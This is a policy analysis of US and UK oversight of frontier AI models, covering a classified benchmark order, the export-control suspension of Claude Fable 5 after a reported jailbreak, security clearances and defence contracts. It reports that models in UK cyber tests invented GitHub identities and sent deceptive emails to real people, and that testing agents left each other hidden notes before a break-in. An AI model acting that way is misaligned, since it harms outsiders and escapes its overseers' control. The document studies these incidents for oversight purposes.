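Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. Officials therefore cannot treat this framework as a licence, but they keep their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a carrier that the government rejected as a partner could not sue under the order.

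The law firm Jones Walker says the review resembles oversight but lacks the power to refuse. That is true of the order on its own, which lets officials inspect and judge a model if the developer agrees but doesn't let them compel a change.

### What the government has put into operation

The clearest binding result so far is a directive that covers the government's own computers and places no duty on developers. CISA issued it on 10 June, changing how civilian agencies decide which software flaws to fix first, according to Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*.

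In early August the White House said it had finished the framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so many people expected to read it. Officials went through it with a group of companies on 4 August but did not publish it. It was still private on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

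Outsiders know about the framework mainly from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reports that a covered model must be closed-source, state of the art and a risk to national security, and that the framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. Officials from several agencies conduct the review. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the developer's employees have limited access. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible.

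The exclusion of open models is odd. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, notes that it leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most, though a voluntary American scheme could hardly have made Alibaba take part. It is more concerning that the scheme leaves out American models whose developers plan to publish the weights. Nobody can recall weights once thousands of people have copied them, so a test before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one, which its developer can still switch off.

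### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government restricted access to two Anthropic models without relying on that order. It directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and the company's own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5, which had been released to the public, and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying, it said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

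Accounts differ on the legal authority for the letter, but the evidence that it came from the Commerce Department is much better than the evidence that it came from the State Department. Anthropic called the letter an export control directive that cited national security authorities, and named no statute. A law firm's note on Mondaq says a US official confirmed that Commerce had issued it, and calls it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Commerce controls exports of civilian technology with military uses, and its Secretary, Howard Lutnick, also confirmed the end of the restrictions, as Bove (2026) reports. The American Conservative's *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI* attributed the letter to the State Department, which controls exports of weapons.

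Export law can treat showing technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's country, which explains why the directive applied to Anthropic's staff. Commerce's main export control statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual rules on public comment and court review. If the directive relied on that Act, Anthropic had few ways to contest it except by negotiating.

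Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards, but the letter gave no details. The company reviewed a demonstration in which Fable was asked to read some software and fix its flaws, and Fable found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It also said that the US government and the UK AI Security Institute were among those who tested Fable's safeguards before launch, and that no tester had found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of tasks. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, so its description of the problem as minor needs checking, though the company said officials had given it only verbal evidence.

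The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce dropped the licence requirement on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, and that access began to return the next day. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse and to cooperate more with the government. Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. He may have meant only the cyber safeguards, but the phrase could also cover what an assistant tells people about a war or an election. A government that can withdraw a product on such grounds has some influence over what the public reads.

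The government showed that it could stop a model within hours, and if Fable had given attackers a way into phone networks, people would have been glad that it could. But export control is a poor tool for this because it restricts users by nationality. The directive would have allowed an American criminal to keep using the model but barred a Canadian defending a hospital.

Something similar may have happened to OpenAI. In late June Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who works for OpenAI, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that GPT-5.6 "appears" to be limited to a small set of American companies at the government's request. The request is plausible but unconfirmed. Ball was not writing on OpenAI's behalf, and he quotes no statement from the company or the government.

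### What a security agency can add

Private testers can test a model only against weaknesses they know about or can find. The NSA also knows of unpublished flaws and has watched foreign agencies break into networks. It could build a copy of a carrier's core network, include a flaw that Chinese hackers are using, and see whether the model finds it without help. If the model did, it could also find the flaw in a real carrier's network.

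Secrecy makes this a better test, because if the tasks were public, a developer might train its model on the answers, even by accident. Hickok (2026) opposes the order's secrecy in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but accepts that classifying the benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. According to IBM's *White House order creates classified benchmark for advanced AI models*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, welcomed the order because the government has knowledge of threats and access to classified systems that companies lack. OpenAI's models would go through the review, but Lehane's point is sound.

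Having a security agency test models before release makes particular sense for encryption. The NSA employs many mathematicians who could assess an attack like Larkfield's without spreading it further. When American companies made discoveries about current encryption, they told the government, and the NSA could then tell operators of sensitive networks to speed up their migration.

However, the agency's knowledge comes from work that conflicts with testing models before release. A flaw in foreign equipment is useful to the NSA only until someone repairs it. Former officials told The Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before warning the company. By then, thieves had obtained the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw. They published the tool, and other hackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals in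 May 2017.

If a model finds a hundred such flaws during its 30 days with the government, someone will have to decide which ones to report. The order says the government's use of submitted models will be restricted, but the restrictions belong in the unpublished framework, so the public can't tell whether the NSA may use a company's unreleased model for its own hacking.

### Approval without a published standard

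Ball agrees that the risks are serious, and he objects less to testing than to how this government has handled it. He argues that the order created a licensing system in practice, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a licence. He expected officials to refuse every request for a general release until they had a standard.

That prediction was too strong, because Fable came back within days, about a month before the White House finished its framework. But Ball was partly right. Anthropic got Fable back by agreeing to terms in private, so another developer could not easily have learned from the case what to do.

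Ball also thinks delay harms safety. Developers learn how their safeguards fail by watching large numbers of people use their models, and defenders can't repair their systems with a model they don't have. If only a few approved organisations have the best models, they will mostly be ones that are already powerful, including the federal government. Ball's employer profits from early releases, since developers recover much of a model's cost in its first few months on sale. His warning about concentrated power doesn't depend on that interest, and it is his more important argument when a technology could control communications.

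Frazier and Rozenshtein saw some of the same dangers in the May draft. They thought a benchmark that outsiders can't see would give officials a way to pick winners, and that carriers that don't become trusted partners might be less prepared for new attacks. But they thought these risks were worth accepting because, without an order, officials would get access case by case through back channels and improvise under pressure when something went wrong. (Rozenshtein has since joined Anthropic, according to Lawfare's *Scaling Laws*.) The Fable suspension looks much like what they feared, except that it happened after Trump had signed the order.

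They also doubted that the government had enough testers, and cited a period in which developers released six models in three months. At that rate, a 30-day review would mean an average of

6 × 30 ÷ 90 = 2

models under test at any time, and the 90-day review in the draft would have meant six. Two sounds manageable, but each may need weeks of work by people who understand both AI and network attacks.

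The civilian body that might supply those people, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is in poor condition. It had agreements with leading developers to test models before release. Ball wrote in June that its staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the preceding crisis and could not communicate with other agencies. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and has $10 million a year. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), it has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Officials dismissed one director within days of hiring him in April, and his successor resigned after a few months.

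Two former officials told the news agency that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers hope this will bring the centre more money and attention, while others fear that political appointees will soften its findings to please the industry. Both could happen, but outsiders would find it hard to notice softened findings because the centre no longer publishes.

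People with quite different politics have criticised the secrecy. Representative Lori Trahan told Nolan's newsletter, Fortune's Eye on AI, that oversight of AI belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, called the process "de facto licensing" behind closed doors. Hickok adds that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role.

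Under the Federation of American Scientists' proposal, the benchmark would stay secret, but non-profit research centres that already work for the Defense Department, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would assess it. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. The centres have secure buildings and take no money from AI developers, but they do take money from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

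Officials could also publish the threshold in general terms without revealing any tasks. For example, they might say that it covers a model that can find and exploit an unknown flaw in common network equipment without human help. They could report how many models they had reviewed, how long each review took and whether they asked for changes. Developers would then know roughly what to expect, and hackers would learn little they could use.

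### Britain's institute

The UK AI Security Institute is a civilian body inside the government's technology department. The Associated Press puts its budget at roughly $80 million a year, about eight times that of the American centre. It publishes many of its findings and some of its testing software. It can draw on British intelligence agencies' knowledge without being one of them, so it can keep dangerous details private and still tell the public what a model did.

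Some of what the institute publishes is awkward for it. Nolan reports that the institute disclosed that Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests in July. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. The models invented identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain software. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off safeguards, and it said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours. It is now adding network controls and live monitoring. A government test can evidently cause the kind of harm it is meant to detect, and if the test were classified, the people who received the emails might never find out why.

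But the institute can't demand a model or block a release. It depends on developers to give it access. In April 2024, five months after leading developers agreed at a summit to testing before release, Politico reported that several companies had yet to provide such access. Access has improved since, partly because companies want the institute's advice and can mention its tests when they launch a product. A company that expected a bad result would have less reason to let the institute test its model.

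The institute helped test Fable's safeguards but had no say in its launch, whereas the US government could withdraw the model without publishing any test. An overseer of communications would need the institute's openness and some power to stop a release, under a law that defines when officials may use that power and lets a company appeal. In its statement, Anthropic asked for a similar statutory process for blocking unsafe models, one that is transparent and based on technical facts. The NSA could contribute its knowledge by supplying secret tests to a civilian body that made the decision.

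### Models that nobody plans to release

Like the mandatory testing that Ramzanali proposed, the American order could miss a model that stays inside the company. The order's 30-day period comes before a planned release to trusted partners. Larkfield has no such plan for the model that can weaken encryption, so the period would never begin. The company could ask the government whether the model is covered, since the order mentions models "under development", but it doesn't have to. Officials also reportedly prefer versions that are almost ready to launch, and by then a developer's staff may have used the model for months.

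OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July took about that long to develop. According to an account of a talk by OpenAI's security researchers, which Nolan summarises, the trouble began more than two months earlier, in early May, when agents testing an unreleased model started to leave notes for one another in an internal software repository.

The reported limit on employees' access would interrupt internal use during a review, but for at most 30 days. It would also give a company whose engineers relied on the new model a reason not to submit it. A directive like the one against Fable would do even less at Larkfield, because its staff are all American and could keep using the model while obeying the directive.

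One federal document addresses this earlier stage. In October NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation, described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices call for developers to watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that it is contained before agents resume work, and notify the government. This is sensible advice for a company in OpenAI's position, but it concerns agents that act without instructions, and Larkfield's engineers would be instructing theirs.

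The British institute has tested models before release, but it too sees only what a developer shows it and has no right to know what else is running.

Lawmakers could tie testing to use instead of release. A developer would have to notify the testers before its staff first used a much more capable model for real work, and the testers could then decide whether to examine it. This would have brought them to Larkfield before the new model wrote any code for the carriers' networks. It would also be expensive, because early versions change quickly and testers can learn only a limited amount about one version by testing the last, so they would have to keep going back. An American centre with $10 million a year could not do that at several companies at once.

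## What can security clearance do, and what can it not?

Because the NSA's benchmark is classified, only people with a security clearance can study its tasks. In the United States, a personnel clearance is a government decision that a person may see classified information, and a facility clearance is a decision that a company may hold or work with it. Some people now want to extend clearance to the staff who build frontier models and the outsiders who check them. Suppose Larkfield's defence contract involves classified information, so the company and some of its engineers already have clearances.

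### Clearing a person

An employee can apply for a personnel clearance only after a contractor decides that the employee needs classified information to carry out a particular contract. The employee then fills in a long questionnaire about relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and past addresses. Investigators check the answers against records and may interview people who know the applicant.

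Officials then apply the 13 criteria listed in the U.S. Army's *Adjudicative Guidelines*, which include allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, finances, criminal conduct and the handling of protected information. They weigh the good against the bad over a person's whole life. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which does most of this vetting, calls this approach the "whole-person concept" in *The Adjudicative Process*. If officials still have any doubt, they must decide against the applicant.

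Even a cleared person may see a particular secret only if their work requires it, a rule called "need-to-know". A Larkfield engineer who protects military networks therefore couldn't read the NSA's benchmark out of curiosity.

Contractors' employees wait an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a Secret one, according to 2026 figures reported by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site. The 243 days consist of 20 to open the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to reach a decision. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics FY2026-Q3* gives a lower figure of 60 days for Top Secret investigations, but that counts only the fastest 90% of cases. The council's reports also combine contractors with soldiers and civil servants, as ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process*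 (2026) points out. Many people start work sooner on a temporary clearance, which officials can grant if early checks find nothing wrong.

Officials used to reinvestigate people every few years. Since the early 2020s they have mostly relied on continuous vetting, in which automated checks of records alert them to new problems. It covers about 984,000 people in industry. In the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, the number of alerts awaiting further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000, so alerts are coming in faster than investigators can resolve them.

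Britain's three main levels of clearance are the Counter Terrorist Check, the Security Check and Developed Vetting, the last of which the inspectors of Huawei's equipment needed. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting*, UK Security Vetting aims to finish 85% of the first two within 25 days and 85% of Developed Vetting within 95. It missed these targets for long periods from 2021. The minister responsible, Dan Jarvis (2025), told Parliament in *United Kingdom Security Vetting* that the service was consistently meeting them again.

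For an AI company, the difference in nationality rules probably matters more than the waiting times. Britain mainly requires a period of residence, usually ten years for Developed Vetting, though it reserves some posts for British citizens. The United States clears non-citizens only in rare cases.

### Clearing a company

A company can't apply for its own clearance either. Under the industrial security regulations (32 CFR Part 117), reproduced in eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company for work that will require classified information. The company must also be an American entity with a record of lawful conduct.

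According to the National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101*, the company has 20 days after DCSA accepts the sponsorship to submit its ownership chart, a list of its key managers and a form about foreign interests. It gets one chance to correct an incomplete package. If it fails, it must find sponsorship again.

The company must have a senior manager responsible for the site, a security officer and an official who runs the programme against insider threats, all cleared at the company's own level. One employee may hold more than one of these roles. DCSA can require other directors and major owners to get clearances, or let the board exclude them from classified information. If the board excludes them, it must certify that they can't harm the company's classified work. At Larkfield, the board might exclude the head of research, even though that person decides what happens to the model that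 can weaken encryption.

The government also looks for foreign ownership, control or influence, and the remedy depends on how much power the foreign investor has. The eCFR describes these main options:

| Foreign investor's position | Possible remedy | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Too few votes to elect a director | Board resolution | The board certifies every year that the investor has no access to secrets |
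| A right to board representation, but no control | Security control agreement | At least one cleared American from outside the company joins the board |
| Effective control | Special security agreement | The investor can't have a board majority, and Top Secret work usually needs a further government finding |
| Ownership that calls for stronger separation | Voting trust or proxy agreement | Cleared Americans vote the investor's shares and run the company independently |

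These rules matter to frontier developers because several have sold shares to state funds in the Gulf and Asia. Larkfield, whose owners are all American, would have little trouble meeting them.

DCSA inspects cleared companies regularly and can arrive without warning. Its inspectors can interview employees in private and examine any area the company controls. The company must also inspect itself at least once a year, and a senior manager must certify the result. If a company can't protect secrets, DCSA can stop it from bidding for new classified work or revoke its clearance.

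On paper, these rights are much stronger than those OpenAI gave its embedded assessors. But DCSA's job is to check whether a company protects classified information. A company can also end the inspections by giving up its classified work while continuing its other research.

### Anthropic's Top Secret clearance

Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), an order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in the company's later dispute with the Pentagon. The clearance allowed Anthropic to support classified national security projects.

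The order doesn't describe the vetting, but the regulations required DCSA to determine that Anthropic was an American company with a lawful record, that its key managers qualified for Top Secret clearances, and that no foreign investor had unacceptable influence over it. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a post by Jones on a recruitment firm's blog, reports that DCSA publishes no processing time for companies, so it is hard to tell whether 18 months was unusually slow.

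The government made separate decisions about Anthropic's technology. In June 2025 it authorised Claude for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified information. Before the Pentagon uses each new Claude model, its staff and the cloud providers test the model's security and compare its answers with those of people and other models. The company's clearance did not replace these tests, which cover only the models the Pentagon intends to use.

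### What clearance leaves out

Clearance is a judgement about whether people and companies can be trusted with state secrets, not about whether a model is safe. An honest, loyal engineer with no debts can still build an agent that brings down a phone network. The regulations forbid companies to use their facility clearance in advertising, which is sensible because customers might mistake it for a safety certificate.

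Clearance also doesn't cover most of the research behind frontier models. Under the executive order that governs classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Nuclear weapons data and some inventions whose owners apply for patents are exceptions, but a mathematical discovery that a company makes with its own money ordinarily belongs to the company and is unclassified. Larkfield's researchers therefore need no clearance to study their attack on encryption. A DCSA inspector could search their cabinets for misplaced military documents but would have no reason to ask what their model can do.

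In May 2026 the Pentagon proposed extending its checks on foreign ownership to unclassified work. McGuireWoods' *DoW Proposed Rule Would Impose New FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026) explains that DCSA currently deals with foreign influence only when a contractor needs access to classified information. The Pentagon argued that foreign adversaries had exploited this gap to obtain sensitive technology, according to Venable's *Foreign Owned Defense Firms Take Note New Rule* (2026). Wiley's *DOD Proposes Expanding FOCI Requirements to Cover Unclassified Contracts* (2026) says the rule could affect up to 37,740 contractors and subcontractors.

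The Pentagon's proposed rule on disclosing foreign ownership would do little to oversee AI developers. It covers awards over $5 million but normally exempts commercial products and services, according to Cooley's *DoD Targets Foreign Ownership Disclosure in Proposed DFARS Rule* (2026). A developer that sold the Pentagon the same model it sold to banks would probably be exempt. Even if the rule applied, officials would learn who owned the developer but not what its models could do.

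### Vetting the staff who can copy a model

The main reason to vet AI staff is the danger of theft. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Most are technical, but some involve bribing or blackmailing an employee, or getting a spy hired. RAND recommends that developers keep fewer copies of the weights, let fewer people use them and set up programmes against insider threats.

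In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner goes further, calling for security clearances and constant monitoring of staff at the leading developers. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House asks more vaguely for security agencies to help companies protect themselves against insiders as well as hackers. In December 2025, Congress told the Pentagon to write security standards for the AI it buys, including standards that address risks from developers' own staff.

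The present clearance system can't vet AI company staff on a large scale. Employees can be cleared only if they need classified information for a contract, and companies may not build up a reserve of cleared staff. Being able to copy a commercial model's weights doesn't by itself qualify a researcher for clearance, so Congress would have to create a separate scheme to vet such people.

Such a scheme would catch some dangerous people, but at a price. Some agencies use polygraphs, or lie detectors, in vetting. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council imagined testing 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. If the test were sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 innocent people would also fail. The chance that somebody who failed was a spy would be

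8 ÷ 1,608 ≈ 0.5%.

A full investigation uses better evidence than a polygraph, but spies are so rare that any broad search will cast suspicion on many more innocent people than spies.

Clearance also doesn't screen out everyone who will later leak secrets. Jack Teixeira, an airman with a Top Secret clearance, posted classified documents on the chat service Discord in 2022 and 2023. His superiors had warned him about how he handled intelligence but let him keep his access to it.

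Technical limits can reduce a developer's dependence on trust. In May 2025 Anthropic said it required two people to authorise access to its most protected weights and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Suppose Larkfield's trillion weights take up one byte each, or 1,000 gigabytes. If only one gigabyte a day could leave unnoticed, a thief would need almost three years to copy them all without being detected.

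The same limit would hardly delay someone stealing the attack on encryption, which is probably far shorter. Once a researcher understands the attack, the company can't take that knowledge back. Vetting and need-to-know rules were designed for such secrets, so the argument for them is stronger for Larkfield's cryptographers than for its staff in general.

Foreign researchers would bear much of the burden if a new scheme copied the present rules. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent, found that in 2022 more of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degrees in China than in the United States. A non-citizen with rare and urgently needed skills can receive limited access to classified information, but not to Top Secret, intelligence or communications security information. A Canadian cryptographer who knew more than anyone else about a weak algorithm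 might therefore be unable to help the government assess it. The Fable directive, which also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, showed how abruptly a nationality rule can interrupt a developer's work.

Researchers with clearances might also publish less. In 1978 the government placed a secrecy order on an encryption device that George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, had tried to patent, and withdrew it after protests. A few years later, a group of academics and officials recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication, but left the final decision to the researcher. Someone who had promised secrecy in return for a clearance would have less freedom to publish, and colleagues would have less chance to find mistakes in the work.

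A narrow scheme could avoid much of this damage. It could cover only people who can copy or alter the most dangerous weights, or who know the details of a discovery like Larkfield's. It could judge them by their conduct and years of residence, as Britain mostly does, rather than by nationality. But it would not stop Larkfield's managers from using the attack themselves.

### Clearing the auditors

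An auditor without a clearance can test Larkfield's agents on public tasks but can't compare the results with the NSA's secret results. If the agency reports only that the model passed, the auditor can't tell whether the agency's benchmark included attacks on phone networks or how close the model came to failing. A cleared auditor could check both, and the accountants who audited Huawei's centre had Developed Vetting clearance for a similar reason.

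Getting a clearance could damage the auditor's independence, however. An audit firm would need a sponsor, and a cleared contractor can sponsor another company. Larkfield could therefore sponsor its own auditor, whose access to classified work might end if Larkfield dropped the contract. A government agency would be a better sponsor, but the auditor would then have to stay on good terms with the agency, which would be awkward if the auditor thought the benchmark was poor.

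Timing is another problem. Larkfield replaces the model behind its agents about every three weeks, so during the average 243-day wait for a Top Secret clearance, it would introduce about

243 ÷ 21 ≈ 12

new versions. An auditor would need cleared staff before the audit began. The defence-funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists wants to assess the benchmark already have them, whereas a small non-profit with foreign staff might not be able to send its best people.

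A cleared auditor may also learn something important and be unable to publish it. The auditor could write a secret report for officials and a public one with the main conclusion, but officials would decide what the public one could include. The contract should at least let auditors say publicly that officials removed something, as METR's terms with Anthropic let METR disclose that the company has redacted something.

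### Clearing Congress's experts

Members of Congress can see classified information without a clearance because their office entitles them to, but their aides need one. At the classified briefing on AI and encryption that Representatives Walkinshaw and Thompson requested in November, a member who isn't a mathematician may not know what to ask, and would not be able to bring an expert who lacks a clearance.

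Aides in House members' personal offices can get Top Secret clearances, but they ordinarily can't get access to sensitive compartmented information, the most closely held intelligence. Each senator may have one personal aide with that access. Demand Progress, which campaigns for stronger congressional oversight, has argued that each House member should be allowed one too. Committee staff have better access, but few of them are experts in both cryptography and AI.

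Clearing one aide for every House member would add 435 people who could leak a secret, and most would not be cryptographers. A small team at the Government Accountability Office, which already has cleared technical staff, would probably be more useful, and any committee could call on it. This would cost little and exclude few people compared with the other two proposals. Its main weakness is that the executive branch investigates the aides' backgrounds, so an administration could delay or obstruct the people sent to question it.

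### The Oppenheimer hearing

Officials who can withdraw an expert's clearance can also exclude that expert from a debate. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the wartime laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, later advised the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1949 he and other advisers opposed a crash programme to build the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. The commission suspended his clearance in December 1953, citing his past ties to communists and his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. Officials had known about most of those ties when they cleared him years earlier.

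A three-member board heard Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954. The FBI had been listening to his conversations with his lawyers, and his lead lawyer, who had no clearance, had to leave the room during secret testimony. The board found that Oppenheimer was loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed by four votes to one on 29 June, a day before his consulting contract expired.

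The Atomic Energy Commission said it revoked Oppenheimer's clearance because of his character and associations, not his opinion of the hydrogen bomb. It had evidence against him, since he admitted lying to security officers during the war about an approach on behalf of Soviet intelligence. But the commission could have ended his access by letting his contract lapse, and the hearing gave other scientists reason to fear that their advice might one day count against them. In December 2022 the Energy Secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision because the process had been unfair.

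An AI researcher who opposed a military use of a model could also have their disagreement mistaken for disloyalty. This would be particularly damaging if the researcher was one of the few people who understood the model's faults.

### How far will the courts look?

Contractors' employees have better protection than Oppenheimer did. William Greene, an aeronautical engineer, lost his clearance and then his job in 1953 because of statements by people he couldn't question. In 1959 the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the President had authorised such a procedure. The following year President Eisenhower gave contractors' employees a right to written reasons, a hearing and, with some exceptions, the chance to question witnesses. But officials can withdraw a temporary clearance without any appeal.

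These procedures take place inside the executive branch, and in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the Supreme Court severely limited review by anyone else. Thomas Egan lost his labourer's job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a clearance, citing his criminal record and past drinking. Justice Harry Blackmun described the case as a "narrow question" of whether the board that hears civil servants' appeals could review the substance of the denial. The Court decided that it could not, though the board could check whether the Navy had followed the right steps. Blackmun wrote that the usual presumption in favour of review "runs aground when it encounters concerns of national security", as quoted in the Fed Circuit Blog's *Department of the Navy v. Egan*.

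Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, objects that officials cite the Egan decision to claim broad and even unchecked presidential power, although the case began as a dispute about what a statute meant. On that reading, Congress could pass a law letting judges review clearance decisions.

The law is less settled on whether courts can already hear a claim that officials denied a clearance for an unconstitutional reason, such as a person's religion or political speech. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights* calls this a recurring source of confusion. The Yale Law Journal essay *Security-Clearance Decisions and Constitutional Rights* found that the federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many of these disputes, had never heard a challenge to the merits of a clearance decision,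 but that several of its judges were open to reconsidering or clarifying the doctrine.

In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to withdraw the clearances of political opponents and critics, including Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. In December a trial judge blocked the order against Zaid, finding that it was probably retaliation and that he had received no individual review. The ruling is encouraging, but it came nine months after the order, and a researcher who needs a clearance to work can't wait that long.

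The danger is greatest for employees who report problems. Contractors must report adverse information about their cleared staff to the government, and according to the regulations, an employee may be unable to sue for defamation over such a report. The rules forbid reports based on rumour, and government hotlines let employees report security violations on classified contracts. But suppose a cleared Larkfield engineer tells an outside auditor about the new model, and the company dismisses her for revealing confidential information. Larkfield might then have to report her to DCSA. Even if the information wasn't classified, the report could put her clearance at risk, and with it her chance of a similar job at any other defence contractor.

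If Congress creates a vetting scheme for AI staff, it should let an independent judge review the evidence behind a refusal, in secret where necessary. It should also state that a protected report to an auditor, a regulator or Congress can't count against the person who made it.

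## Does a defence contract make an AI company more accountable?

Larkfield has clearances only because the Pentagon buys its models. Unlike a clearance, a purchase contract can let officials test the product, set security rules and stop paying. But the contract makes Larkfield answerable to the Pentagon as a customer, and the Pentagon may want to use the product in ways the public would oppose. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic went to court over how much power such a customer has.

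### What the customer can demand

A defence contract can let officials test a product before they accept it. The Pentagon could run one of Larkfield's agents on a copy of a military network and reject it if it failed. Standard clauses also require contractors that hold sensitive defence information to follow NIST's security rules and report cyber incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than California usually requires of AI developers. However, the clauses mainly protect the systems that hold the Pentagon's information, so they might not apply to a theft from Larkfield's separate research computers.

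If the Pentagon has agreed to cover a supplier's costs, its auditors can examine the supplier's accounts. They can examine much less when the Pentagon buys a commercial product at a fixed price, as it often does with software. In either case, they are looking for overcharging. A thorough cost audit might show how much computing Larkfield had billed to the contract, but not what the company's new model can do.

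The Pentagon can end most contracts whenever that suits the government, even if the supplier has done nothing wrong, as long as it pays for the work already done. A supplier that lies to get paid also risks a suit under the False Claims Act. Employees can bring such a suit on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. If Larkfield certified that only approved models had written its military software, but its engineers had used the unreleased one, an employee who knew this might have a case.

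Some AI purchases come with fewer of these protections. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was an "other transaction", a kind of deal that Congress exempted from most procurement rules so that the military could buy prototypes quickly.

The public usually can't enforce any of these terms. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), a Californian county that ran clinics sued drug makers, alleging that they charged more than their agreements with the federal government allowed. The Supreme Court held that the county couldn't sue, even though the agreements existed to help clinics like its own. A phone customer whom Larkfield's agent had cut off would have an even weaker claim under a contract to protect military networks.

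The Pentagon could go beyond the standard terms and require Larkfield to report any discovery that affects military encryption. Larkfield might agree in order to keep the business. That would be one of the few ways under existing law for an outsider to learn about the new model. But Larkfield could give up the contract. And the carriers would hear about a discovery only if officials passed the warning on.

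### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Most of what the public knows about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon comes from emails and sworn statements described in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, on other companies' platforms. That July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

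Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one. For example, it allowed offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

In autumn 2025, while Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, officials insisted on a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei told Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic also believed that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.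 On 9 January 2026, while the negotiations continued, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

The Pentagon also complained that an Anthropic executive, speaking to a software supplier, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports that Anthropic put in the court record identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The record doesn't show whether the executive's concern was about reliability, ethics or law. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

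Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers would never have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a finding that lets the government exclude a supplier's products from its own and its contractors' systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

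### Two threats

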